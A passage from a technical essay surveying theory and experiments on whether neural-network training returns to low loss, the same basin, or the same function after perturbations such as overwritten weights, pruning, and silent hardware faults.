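The bracket in the formula is positive when x² is less than 252, so an estimate closer to zero than about 15.87 keeps its sign and goes to the root on its own side. At exactly 0 the slope is zero, and the program stops as if it had succeeded. The stopping rule's tolerance means it also stops within about 1.25 billionths of zero. An estimate of √252 makes the bracket zero, so a single step moves it to the hilltop at 0.

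At √502, about 22.4, the bracket equals −1. With exact arithmetic, each step would reverse the estimate's sign without changing its size, so the program would run forever. Beyond that point, the estimate grows in size with every step. From 30, it reaches a 168-digit number in six steps. The square of that number is too large for Python's standard number format, so the program fails with an error.

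The descent lemma does not rule this out because the curvature of this loss, 12x² − 8, grows without limit, so no single β bounds it on the whole line. With a step size of 0.001, the condition η < 2/β holds only up to about 12.9 on either side of zero. Between 12.9 and 22.4, the program still converges from nearly every point, but the lemma does not guarantee it. Cutting the step size to a tenth would move the edge from 22.4 to about 70.7, but the program would need roughly ten times as many steps. No fixed step size prevents divergence after every push, although a small enough one exists for any given push.

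### Saddle points

Descent can stop at the hilltop at 0 without reaching a minimum, and in higher dimensions it can also stop at saddle points. A strict saddle is a stationary point where the loss curves downward in at least one direction. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) that a run from a random starting point has zero probability of converging to a strict saddle if the step size is below 1/β. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the result to several other training methods and counts local maxima as strict saddles, so the theorem also covers the hilltop.

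Lee and colleagues illustrate the idea with the function

f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y²

It has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a saddle at (0, 0). A gradient step multiplies x by 1 − η and changes y to (1 + η)y − ηy³. If y is zero, it stays zero and the run converges to the saddle. If y is small but nonzero, it grows by a factor of about 1 + η at each step and the run moves away. Only starting points on the line y = 0 lead to the saddle, and a random point has zero probability of lying on that line.

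The general proof follows the same pattern. Near a strict saddle, the points that lead into it form a thin set like this line. A step size below 1/β makes each step reversible, so the set stays thin when traced back through all the earlier steps. Some networks have whole lines of stationary points, and *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the theorem to such cases.

Random noise added to the weights will therefore almost never send a run to a strict saddle, but a structured perturbation can. For example, the network with two weights and output abx has loss (ab − 2)², and a run can settle at a = b = √2. Flipping the sign of b raises the loss to 16. Each step of descent then shrinks both weights equally, so a and b remain exact opposites and the run converges to a = b = 0, a strict saddle where the loss is 4. The loss falls at every step and the gradient tends to zero,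 as the descent lemma requires, but the loss never returns to zero. Adding a tiny random number to b after the flip would almost certainly let the run escape.

Escaping can take a long time, though. In the square-root program, an estimate of one millionth grows by 0.8% per step, and the loss takes nearly 1,900 steps to fall below 0.1, compared with about 105 from an estimate of 1. Each further tenfold reduction in the starting estimate adds about 290 steps.

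With many saddles, the delays can multiply. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed a smooth loss in d dimensions on which a run passes close to d saddles in turn. As it leaves each saddle, it gets closer to the thin set that leads into the next, so each escape takes longer than the previous one by a constant factor. If that factor were 1.7, the twentieth escape would take about 24,000 times as long as the first. Du and colleagues proved that plain gradient descent stays well away from every local minimum for a number of steps that grows exponentially with d. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, found that escaping a saddle can take exponential time with only two parameters.

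A version of gradient descent that perturbs itself avoids this delay. When the gradient is small and the algorithm has not added noise recently, it moves the parameters by a small random amount. Du and colleagues showed that this version takes about the same time to escape each saddle and reaches a minimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with d. On this surface, gradient descent needs perturbations to reach a minimum in a practical time. The surface is a constructed example, however, and Sutherland's notes cite a proof that, under some conditions, deep linear networks (networks with many layers but no nonlinear steps) train without exponential delays.

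### Runs that never settle

A gradient that tends to zero does not guarantee that the parameters settle anywhere. Suppose a classifier has one weight w and the loss

L(w) = ln(1 + e^(−w))

which is the usual loss for a yes-or-no question. The slope is −1/(1 + e^w), which is never zero, so w grows forever. Starting from w = 0 with η = 1, it takes 10 steps to bring the loss below 0.1, about 100 to get below 0.01 and about 1,000 to get below 0.001.

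If someone then resets w to its value after 10 steps, the loss returns to 0.001 in about 1,000 more steps. But this loss has no local minima. On Shah's reading of Flint, the target set contains all the local minima, so here it would be empty and the run could not count as having recovered. The definition works only if the target is low loss. Full-sized classifiers have the same problem unless weight decay keeps their weights from growing endlessly, because a network that gets every training example right can lower this kind of loss further by scaling up its output weights.

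Networks that predict numbers instead of categories can also drift indefinitely. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes channels along which the loss falls extremely slowly while the output weights of two or more neurons grow toward plus or minus infinity and their input weights become equal. Gradient descent and related methods often enter these channels, and the runs appear to have settled at flat local minima unless they are inspected carefully.

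Lee and colleagues give conditions that rule out such drifting. For example, it cannot happen if the parameters stay within a finite region and the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. The loss is analytic for networks built from smooth functions such as GELU or tanh, but not for networks that use ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.

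Standard training also violates the conditions of the descent lemma. Sutherland describes experiments by Cohen and colleagues in which the sharpest curvature during a run usually rose to about 2/η, where the lemma stops guaranteeing that a step lowers the loss, and then hovered there. With small batches, a step based on the estimated gradient can also point uphill on the full loss.

A weaker theorem covers stochastic gradient descent. With a suitable step size, the expected length of the gradient falls below any chosen ε at some step in the run, though not necessarily the last. The number of steps needed grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε can require 16 times as many.

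Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, tested whether the usual assumptions hold during real training runs. One measurement compares the direction of the gradient with the direction to the endpoint of an earlier run. On a convex loss, which has no separate valleys, this ratio is at least 1. It stayed above 0.5 for an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset and above 0.1 for the language model BERT. For GPT-2 it was negative, so the downhill direction on balance pointed away from the earlier run's endpoint. They concluded that none of the assumptions they tested reliably explains how well training works.

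### Poor local minima

A run that settles at a minimum may settle at a bad one. Sutherland's example is a single ReLU neuron that outputs max(0, wx) and has to learn to output 1 when x is 1. If w is positive, the loss is (w − 1)². For every negative w, the neuron outputs 0, so the loss is 1 and the slope is zero.

Suppose this neuron has settled at w = 1 and someone overwrites w with −1. The loss jumps to 1 and stays there. Every negative w is technically a local minimum, since no small change lowers the loss. If the target set contains all the local minima, the run is already back in it before gradient descent takes a step.

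Full-sized ReLU networks can have the same fault from the start. Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) proved in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* that training a fully connected network has a positive probability of never approaching the lowest achievable loss. The result covers SGD, Adam and many other optimizers. Random starting weights can leave neurons inactive for every input, and training then never changes the weights feeding into them. The theorem does not give the size of this probability in ordinary networks, and it could be tiny. Do, Jentzen and Riekert also proved that failure is likely in sufficiently deep networks.

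A network can also get stuck when every neuron is active. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) studied a "student" network that learns to copy a fixed "teacher" network. Both have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and the student can copy the teacher perfectly when the two have the same number of neurons. Yet when the researchers simulated continuous descent from 10,000 random starting points, many runs ended at one of a few distinct loss levels above zero.

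Each level corresponds to a particular number of student neurons that point opposite to the teacher's. The other neurons compensate for them until the gradient is zero, which keeps the reversed neurons from turning around. The student is then in a stable minimum, so a small perturbation will not get it out.

Extra neurons in the student make these traps easier to avoid. When the teacher had 17 neurons, students with 17 or 18 neurons still ended at several of the bad loss levels, but the final losses of students with 19 clustered near zero.

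Adding neurons does not always remove poor local minima, though. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, constructed a teacher with two inputs and three hidden neurons for which such minima exist at every student width of three neurons or more. They also proved that adding a skip connection, here a learned linear path straight from input to output, removes every poor minimum whose output weights are non-negative. This result requires the teacher to have positive output weights and features that lie in a plane, and the student to be at least as wide as the teacher.

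Zimmermann and colleagues proved that poor minima exist, while Huang and colleagues measured how often gradient descent reaches such minima from random starting points. A poor minimum that random runs almost never reach may matter little in ordinary training or under random noise. But someone who knew where it was could place the weights there, and plain gradient descent would not move them.

### What theorems about wide networks add

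A vanishing gradient would guarantee low loss if the gradient could vanish only where the loss does. The toy network nearly has this property, because its slope satisfies

(slope)² = 16θ² × L(θ)

While θ is at least 1, the squared slope is therefore at least 16 times the loss. Between 1 and √2 the curvature is at most 16, so the descent lemma with η = 0.001 shows that each step lowers the loss by at least 1.58%. If someone overwrites θ with 1, this guarantees that the loss falls from 1 to below 0.1 within 144 steps, and it actually takes about 105.

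The general form of this condition is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, ‖∇L‖² ≥ cL for some positive constant c. Combined with the descent lemma, it gives

L(after a step) ≤ [1 − cη(1 − ηβ/2)] × L(before the step)

so the loss shrinks toward zero by at least a fixed percentage each time. Where the inequality holds, recovery of the loss is a theorem.

Researchers have proved versions of this for very wide networks using neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory. A wide enough network can fit its training data by changing each weight very little, so training stays near the random starting weights, in a region where the inequality holds. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, notes that these proofs typically need a width that grows as a high power of the number of training examples. The networks in these proofs also behave almost like linear models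 and barely change their internal features, unlike most networks in practical use.

The NTK guarantee still holds after a perturbation that keeps the weights inside the region, but a larger perturbation can move them outside it, where these proofs no longer apply. The guarantee therefore covers only a limited set of perturbations, just as Krakovna and Kumar's definition of robustness depends on a chosen set of contexts.

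Wang proved a convergence theorem that does not require the weights to stay in this region. It covers many modern architectures, including a common type of transformer, the design behind large language models. From almost any starting point, with a suitable step size, the loss keeps falling until the gradient is below a chosen threshold. The theorem requires one layer to be wider than the number of training examples times the number of values in each output, which means more than 500,000 neurons for 50,000 examples with 10 values each.

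The theorem replaces the constant c with a quantity that is positive at every step but may shrink as training continues. Wang also shows that every stationary point outside an exceptional set of measure zero is a global minimum. This doesn't guarantee low loss, because a set of measure zero can still contain a high-loss point that a run approaches without ever reaching.

The toy network with its corrupted training example (correct output −2) shows how this can happen. The squared slope is again 16θ² times the loss, yet descent settles at θ = 0, the only point where the slope is zero, and the loss there is 4. That is the lowest loss this network can reach, but this does not follow from the inequality alone.

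Wang's result is also compatible with poor minima that exist at every width. Zimmermann and colleagues average the loss over infinitely many possible inputs, so no network is wider than the number of examples. They also use ReLU, which is not analytic, and Wang's theorem requires analytic functions.

### When training itself makes recovery harder

Theorems about random starting weights may have little bearing on a network that has already been training for a long time, because training can leave the weights a worse starting point for learning something else. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, where plasticity means the ability to learn new things. Philosophers use the word for the ability to reach one goal from many starting points.

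In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on a long sequence of tasks that did not get harder. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a simple linear model, and with some step sizes they did worse.

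A new task changes the loss, so this experiment tests recovery from changed data, not from overwritten weights. The early results show that training could find good solutions from fresh weights. After 2,000 tasks, the same training procedure no longer found comparable solutions in the time allowed. This does not contradict the descent lemma, because the loss can fall throughout a task and still end too high.

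In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk by trial and error. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though the friction of the floor was held constant. By 20 million steps, the ant was failing every time. The loss still changed during training, because the ant's own behaviour determined the data it learned from. Most of the network's neurons had become inactive, which is the same problem as with the single ReLU neuron, but on a larger scale.

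Keeping the weights small helped in many cases. Continual backpropagation, which gives a small fraction of little-used neurons new random weights at each step, kept networks able to learn for as long as the experiments ran. As with saddle points, adding randomness made training more reliable. Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent alone is not enough for sustained learning.

Language models show a milder version of the effect. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. After each rotation, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. Every model eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly. The decline started after the first rotation for the smallest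 model and after the seventh for one with 83 million parameters.

They estimated that the decline begins after about

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens (pieces of text), where P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77%. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts that it begins after about 1.8 trillion tokens, although this is well outside the range they tested. The effect was small enough for differences between the languages to obscure it in some measurements.

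Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained them on a constant mixture of the eight languages. Long training on unchanging data can therefore leave a network less able to adapt when the data change. Someone who tests recovery only early in training could overestimate how well the same network would cope later. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that plasticity loss is less serious when tasks change gradually than when they switch abruptly, as they do in most experiments.

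### Theorem and observation

The toy network and the ReLU neuron follow the same update rule. If someone overwrites the parameter with −1, the toy network's loss returns to zero, but the neuron's stays at 1. This difference must therefore come from their loss surfaces.

For plain descent with small enough steps on a smooth loss that is bounded below, the theorems guarantee that after a push the loss will not rise and the gradient will converge to zero. If the push is random, the run will also almost certainly not converge to a strict saddle. The theorems guarantee that the loss will return to its old level only on surfaces where something like the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality holds. In most practical networks, that return is an observed fact about the surface.

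Descent alone does not always return a run to low loss, so if that is what recovery means, the claim that recovery would have happened anyway is too strong. Even when the run does return to low loss, that does not determine which basin it ends in.

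## Whether perturbed training returns to the same basin

When an image classifier is trained from scratch, almost any perturbation at the very start of training makes it end in a different loss basin from an unperturbed copy. Later in training, it usually ends in the same basin as the copy, even after much larger perturbations.

### When the destination becomes fixed

Frankle and colleagues (2020) used the ordinary noise of SGD as the perturbation. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the data in a different random order. The different batches pushed the copies in slightly different directions at every step.

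When they made the copies at the very start, every network except the smallest ended up with a large barrier. Along the line between the two copies, the error rose to the level of random guessing. Copies made later ended in the same basin:

| Network | Images | Training needed before copies share a basin |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.5% |
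| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (larger photographs) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

These figures measure error on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 took longer to settle, and Inception-v3 did not settle at any of the splitting points they tried.

Copies made late in training also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the result. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the late copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run, restarting the learning rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from before, so the result depended on the state of the network at the split rather than the training time remaining.

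### A push to a single weight

SGD noise continues throughout training, so this experiment can't show whether the copies separate because of the first few batches or the thousands that follow. Kwok and colleagues instead perturbed one copy once, then trained both copies on identical batches with deterministic arithmetic. Without the perturbation, the copies stayed exactly the same, so any difference at the end came from it.

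They used two kinds of push. A Gaussian push adds random numbers drawn from the distribution that set the network's initial weights. A batch push is one extra gradient step on a separately drawn batch, rescaled to a chosen size. They measured both relative to the size of the initial weights. For ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, the results were:

| Time of the push | Size of the push | Result |
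|---|---|---|
| Start of training | One weight, changed by less than normal hardware noise | Different basins |
| Start of training | 0.01% of initial scale | Different basins, with a large barrier |
| 0.5% of the way through | Same small pushes | Much lower barriers |
| Halfway through | Well below 10% of initial scale | Same basin |
| Halfway through | About 10% of initial scale | Different basins |

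The perturbed networks finished with an average training loss of about 0.13 and classified about 89% of test images correctly. Shah reads Flint as accepting any local minimum as the target, and by that standard the runs perturbed early differ little from those perturbed late. If the target is one particular loss basin, the early runs failed to recover and most of the late ones succeeded.

The toy network shows how timing can matter this much. If θ starts at 0.001, close to the hilltop, subtracting 0.002 makes descent end at −√2 instead of √2. Once descent has brought θ to 1, the subtraction must exceed 1 to have the same effect. A real network's starting point may be less like a hilltop, but its basin of attraction also seems to extend further from the current parameters as training continues.

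Gaussian and batch pushes both caused large barriers at the start of training, which suggests that the early sensitivity comes from the state of the network rather than the direction of the push. Direction mattered more later in training, when the networks tolerated Gaussian pushes better than batch pushes of the same size. A test that used only Gaussian pushes would therefore have made training look more robust than it was.

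Kwok and colleagues named their paper after the butterfly effect in chaotic systems, where small differences grow exponentially. The comparison is loose, because neither the distance between their networks nor the barrier grew exponentially.

They also tried to make the start of training less sensitive. A wider, shallower network helped, and so did raising the learning rate more gradually at the beginning. Combining the two helped further but did not remove the barriers. Switching to the Adam optimizer made the runs less stable. They report in the main text that larger batches improve stability and weight decay reduces it, but they report the opposite for both in an appendix.

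### Reordered and rescaled networks

Reordering neurons can create a barrier by itself, so Kwok and colleagues used an algorithm to reorder one copy's neurons so that its weights matched the other's as closely as possible. When they measured the barrier again, it had not shrunk. A better matching algorithm might have reduced it, but they think this is unlikely because the same kind of algorithm does lower barriers between networks that start from different random weights.

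Rescaling can also create a barrier. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) derives cases in which the barrier between two minima can be arbitrarily high. For example, a network with output abx and loss (ab − 2)² has equivalent solutions at (a, b) = (1, 2) and (4, 0.5). Halfway along the straight line between them, the weights are (2.5, 1.25), their product is 3.125, and the loss is about 1.27. On the line between (1, 2) and a third solution, (100, 0.02), the loss reaches about 2,401. Yet the zero-loss curve ab = 2 joins all three solutions.

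Rescaling is less of a worry for copies that start almost identical. When gradient descent takes very small steps, a² and b² in this network change by the same amount, so a² − b² stays constant. Two copies with nearly the same initial weights therefore keep nearly the same balance between a and b. Large learning rates can break this rule, but the rule still makes rescaling an unlikely explanation for barriers as large as those Kwok and colleagues found.

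### Pre-trained networks

Fine-tuning means training a network on a new task after it has already learned another, in a stage called pre-training. Kwok and colleagues found that a pre-trained ResNet-50 was very stable, as one might expect of a network long past the sensitive early phase. After long pre-training on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 kinds of object, they fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and perturbed one copy almost as soon as fine-tuning began. Perturbations of up to 1% of the initial scale left no measurable barrier.

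The copies still ended far apart. After a push of 0.001%, their final weights were 39.4 apart, and a push a thousand times larger increased that distance only to 40.4. The distance therefore barely depended on the size of the push. Two networks could also be far apart and still share a loss basin.

The pattern was different in language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. The longest-trained checkpoint had the largest barriers on two of the five tasks, judging whether a passage answers a question and judging whether one text implies another. The researchers suggest that the model may have fitted its pre-training data too closely and become fragile.

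More pre-training also sometimes reduced stability in OLMo, a text-generating model with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on maths problems, starting from checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. Among vision transformers, which are image models, one with an extra round of training had barriers about ten times as high as one of the same size without it.

Fine-tuning replaces the old loss with a new one, so a network deep inside a basin of the old loss landscape may not be protected on the new one. Within each fine-tuning run, earlier and larger perturbations still tended to cause higher barriers.

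### Returning after pruning

In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that a network can lose a fifth of its weights near the start of training and still return to the same solution, provided that the deletion does not come too early. This seems surprising if early training is so sensitive.

They studied iterative magnitude pruning, a method for shrinking networks. It trains a network to the end and permanently deletes the 20% of weights closest to zero. It then resets the surviving weights to their values at an early step, the rewind point, and trains again. Repeating the cycle produces smaller and smaller networks. Since a deleted weight is a weight fixed at zero, one can measure the barrier between a smaller network and its predecessor in the usual way.

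For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, rewinding to step 2,000 worked. Once pruning was well under way, each retrained network ended in the same low-loss region as the one before and was about as accurate as the full network. Rewinding to step 0 or 250 achieved neither result. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, rewinding to step 5,000 worked, but rewinding to step 0 or 1,250 did not.

Paul and colleagues then replaced the deletion with a random push of the same length. Wherever pruning had worked, the randomly pushed network also ended in the same region. Unlike the pattern of deleted weights, which depends on which weights were small at the end of training, a random push contains no information about the old solution. The network's state at the rewind point must therefore already have largely determined where descent would go.

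These results fit Kwok and colleagues' finding of early sensitivity. Step 2,000 is also where Frankle and colleagues found that ResNet-20 becomes stable to SGD noise, and the failed rewinds went back to earlier steps. The pushes also differ greatly in size. If a network's weights followed a bell curve, deleting the smallest fifth would move the weights by about 6.5% of the length of the weight vector, and deleting a random fifth would move them by about 45%. The real figure probably lies between these, because weights small at the end of training may have been larger at the rewind point. In Kwok and colleagues' experiment, barriers from pushes of 0.01% had already fallen sharply after 0.5% of training. A network plausibly needs longer before it can absorb a push hundreds of times larger.

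Even with a late rewind point, after enough rounds of pruning the retrained network no longer returns to the previous network's region, and its accuracy falls. Changes can also add up over rounds in which the network does return. On ImageNet, each accurate network shared a low-loss region with the next, but a barrier separated the earliest from the last.

The network with output abx shows how this is possible. If we start at (a, b) = (1, 2), multiply a by 1.2 and divide b by 1.2, the barrier between the old and new settings is about 0.0003. After ten such moves, the barrier between the first and last settings is about 4.7. An experimenter who compared each network only with its predecessor would report ten successful returns and miss the overall change.

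### Faulty hardware

The perturbations so far came from experimenters, but faulty chips can also disturb training. Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. Google estimated that silent data corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues trained a language model on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They repeated the training on a healthy machine with the same data and order of operations, so any difference came from the faults. The faults changed the gradient by at most 5.1% of its length.

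During pre-training, the loss was almost identical on the faulty and healthy machines, but the weights drifted steadily apart. The drift rate was similar on most of the faulty machines, even though some made errors far more often than others. One machine made no errors before step 450, and its weights began to drift soon afterward. Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault mainly starts the separation, while the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the runs separate.

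They also say that the faults pushed the models toward different local minima. Their evidence is the distance between the models' weights, which is not enough to show this, since Kwok and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-50 copies were also far apart and had no barrier between them. It is still plausible that the models ended up in different basins, because many of the machines made errors during the early, sensitive part of training.

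Fine-tuning was less smooth. On one question-answering task, the loss spiked on three of the faulty machines. On two of them it came back down, and the finished models performed normally. On the third, the spike came near the end of training, and the finished model had an accuracy of zero. With more steps, training might have repaired this damage too.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, controlled the faults directly by flipping bits in the numbers that a chip was multiplying. Every faulty run ended with different weights from its fault-free copy, including runs whose loss was normal. For a model with 60 million parameters, the effect of one type of fault on the loss depended on how often it occurred:

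| Share of training steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

Because a fault occurred at every step, training could not correct one error before the next. Subtracting 0.005 after each step caused the same problem in the toy network.

In longer runs, the faults came about once every 100 steps and lasted up to five steps each. After 10,000 steps, the 60-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.61, compared with 3.50 without faults. Models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters also ended with a higher loss. Training kept recovering, in the sense that the loss kept falling, but the faulty runs were 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind healthy ones, or 30 to 40 steps per fault.

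Training did not recover when a fault made a gradient so large that its square overflowed to infinity. AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, divides each update by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. One infinite square makes that average permanently infinite. Every later update is then a finite number divided by infinity, which is zero, so the affected weights freeze. Most training runs avoid this by shrinking any gradient that exceeds a set length. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned this protection off, a single corrupted gradient stalled training.

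This is the weakness Flint describes in systems where one part optimizes a separate part. The running average belongs to the optimizing part.

The size of the jump in the loss is also a poor guide to how long the damage lasts. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different calculations inside two small language models and recorded the largest gap in loss between the faulty and clean runs, as well as the gap at the last step. Faults in the "value" calculations and several other parts of the network caused large spikes that mostly faded. Faults in the "queries" and "keys", which determine how much attention the model gives to each earlier word, caused only small spikes but left the largest gaps at the end.

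Xia and colleagues think this happens because later calculations hide most of the query and key errors from the loss. But the model still attends to the wrong words, which affects how its weights change. Each run had only about eight to ten faulty steps and ended within 1,000 steps of the first possible fault, so the gaps might have closed with more training. Even so, judging these faults by the spikes they caused would have ranked them mostly in the wrong order.

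### How noise can pull training back

SGD could in principle move from one solution to another along the curved low-loss paths that join them, but it rarely does. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) propose in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that noise makes such moves rare by pushing training toward places where the loss surface is less sharply curved.

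To see how this works, picture a valley whose floor runs in the direction y, with two steep directions, x₁ and x₂, across it. Let the loss be

L = h(y) + ½g(y)(x₁² + x₂²)

where h(y) is the height of the floor and g(y) is the steepness of the walls. Suppose that descent on this loss also receives random kicks of strength T. Physicists would call T the temperature. In SGD it is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

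At any given y, the kicks spread x₁ out and the walls pull it back toward zero. The average of x₁² settles at T/g(y), and so does the average of x₂². Steeper walls therefore allow less spread. The slope of the loss along the valley is

h′(y) + ½g′(y)(x₁² + x₂²)

If the movement across the valley is much faster than the movement along it, we can replace the squares with their averages:

h′(y) + ½g′(y) × 2T/g(y) = h′(y) + T g′(y)/g(y)

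This is the slope of a new function:

F(y) = h(y) + T ln g(y)

On average, the system descends F, which physicists call the free energy. The noise contributes the term T ln g(y), which acts as an effective potential. If the floor is flat, h′(y) is zero and only this term remains, so the system drifts toward smaller g, where the walls are gentler. Di Carlo and colleagues use one steep direction instead of two. The same calculation then gives ½T ln g(y), but they omit the factor of ½, which changes the strength of the pull but not its direction.

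The noise can even carry the system uphill. Suppose the walls are four times as steep at y = 1 as at y = 0, with g(y) = 10 × 4^y, and the floor is lower by 0.01 at y = 1. Going from y = 0 to y = 1 then has these effects:

| Noise T | Change in floor height | Change in T ln g | Change in F | Average drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | Toward y = 1 |
| 0.005 | −0.01 | +0.0069 | −0.0031 | Toward y = 1 |
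| 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.0139 | +0.0039 | Toward y = 0, where the floor is higher |

The effect grows with the number of steep directions. On a flat floor with two steep directions, in the long run the system is four times as likely to be near y = 0 as near y = 1. With 20 steep directions that all become four times as steep, it is about a million times as likely.

Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They trained networks from different random starts, found low-loss paths between them, and measured the curvature along each path. The curvature rose sharply away from the ends, even where the loss was nearly constant. They then placed networks partway along one path and trained them with SGD. The networks drifted back to the nearest end, although the loss rose slightly on the last stretch. They drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning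 rates, as the formula predicts.

This return happened under an artificial restriction. After every 15 steps of SGD, Di Carlo and colleagues moved the network back to the nearest point on the path. Without this correction, the network drifted off the path. Correcting it after every step would have removed the effect, because the noise takes several steps to spread the weights across the valley. The experiment therefore shows that a force acts along the path, but not that ordinary training would return to the end of it. Their method of finding paths may also favour some kinds of path over others.

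They found a related pattern without this restriction when they repeated Frankle and colleagues' splitting experiment. As they moved the split later in training, the loss barrier between the finished networks soon disappeared, but a bump in the curvature between them persisted for later splits. So even two networks in the same loss basin may have a sharply curved region between them that noisy training is unlikely to cross.

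### Descent on a different function

The loss rose over the last stretch of the path back to an earlier solution, which looks like the evidence the third view requires. If training simply lowered the loss, that rise should not have happened. A likelihood ratio comparing "training has this solution as its target" with "training descends the loss" would therefore favour the first.

But the second hypothesis misdescribes SGD. In the valley example, the ordinary update rule with added noise produces the whole effect, so the drift is not evidence of anything beyond that rule. The pull also doesn't depend on where the network has been. Di Carlo and colleagues' networks went to the nearest end of the path, and a network placed near the other end should go there instead.

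The drift is still descent, but on F rather than on the loss. F also differs from the average loss with the jitter included. In the valley, the jitter adds ½g(y) × 2T/g(y) = T to the average loss at every y, so the average loss rises by 0.01 when the system drifts from y = 1 to y = 0. The system is therefore moving away from its target if the target is low loss, but if the target is low F, the system is approaching it and would do so again after a push along the valley.

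An experimenter can also retarget training by changing the strength of the noise. In the table, doubling T from 0.005 to 0.01 reverses the drift, though the data and the loss function stay the same. In SGD, halving the batch size would roughly double T. Di Carlo and colleagues saw the drift change speed but not reverse, so it is still unclear whether real networks can be redirected this way.

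## Whether the same function comes back

A network can return to its old loss and still respond to unfamiliar inputs differently than it did before. The toy network with output θ² + θ(x − 1) is built to do this, but ordinary language models do it too.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. All started from the same pre-trained weights and used the same examples. They differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small output layer.

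Juneja and colleagues looked for separate basins by measuring the largest barrier on any stretch of the straight line between each pair of networks. The networks fell into two groups, with larger barriers between the groups than within them. They then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect reliance on shortcuts. For example, "The nurse called the pilot" does not imply "The pilot called the nurse", but a network that only checks for shared words will judge that it does.

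| Accuracy | Larger group (88 networks) | Smaller group (12 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS pairs with shared words but no implication | 30.1% | 9.6% |

Both groups often fell for the shortcut on the HANS pairs, but the smaller group almost always did. Its best network scored about 16%, where random guessing would score 50%. The smaller group treated sentences as unordered collections of words. The larger group had picked up a rule based on grammar, but it tended to assume that a sentence implies any complete phrase inside it, so that "If the nurse called, the pilot left" would imply "The nurse called".

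More training did not reliably remove the difference. On a related task, recognizing duplicate questions, networks near the edge of the smaller group sometimes drifted toward the larger group, but those near the smaller group's centre became more firmly part of it. Networks in the same basin could also differ in function. Within the larger group, scores on the HANS pairs had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

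The networks do not always split into groups. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained for longer, showed no clear groups and did better on the HANS pairs. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 BERT networks stood apart. Training the output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network also largely removed the groups.

### A bad start that the training data cannot reveal

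In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) produced a much larger difference by choosing the starting weights. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels in the copies, gave every copy a random label and trained a network until it had memorized the labels. They then trained the same network on the original images with the correct labels.

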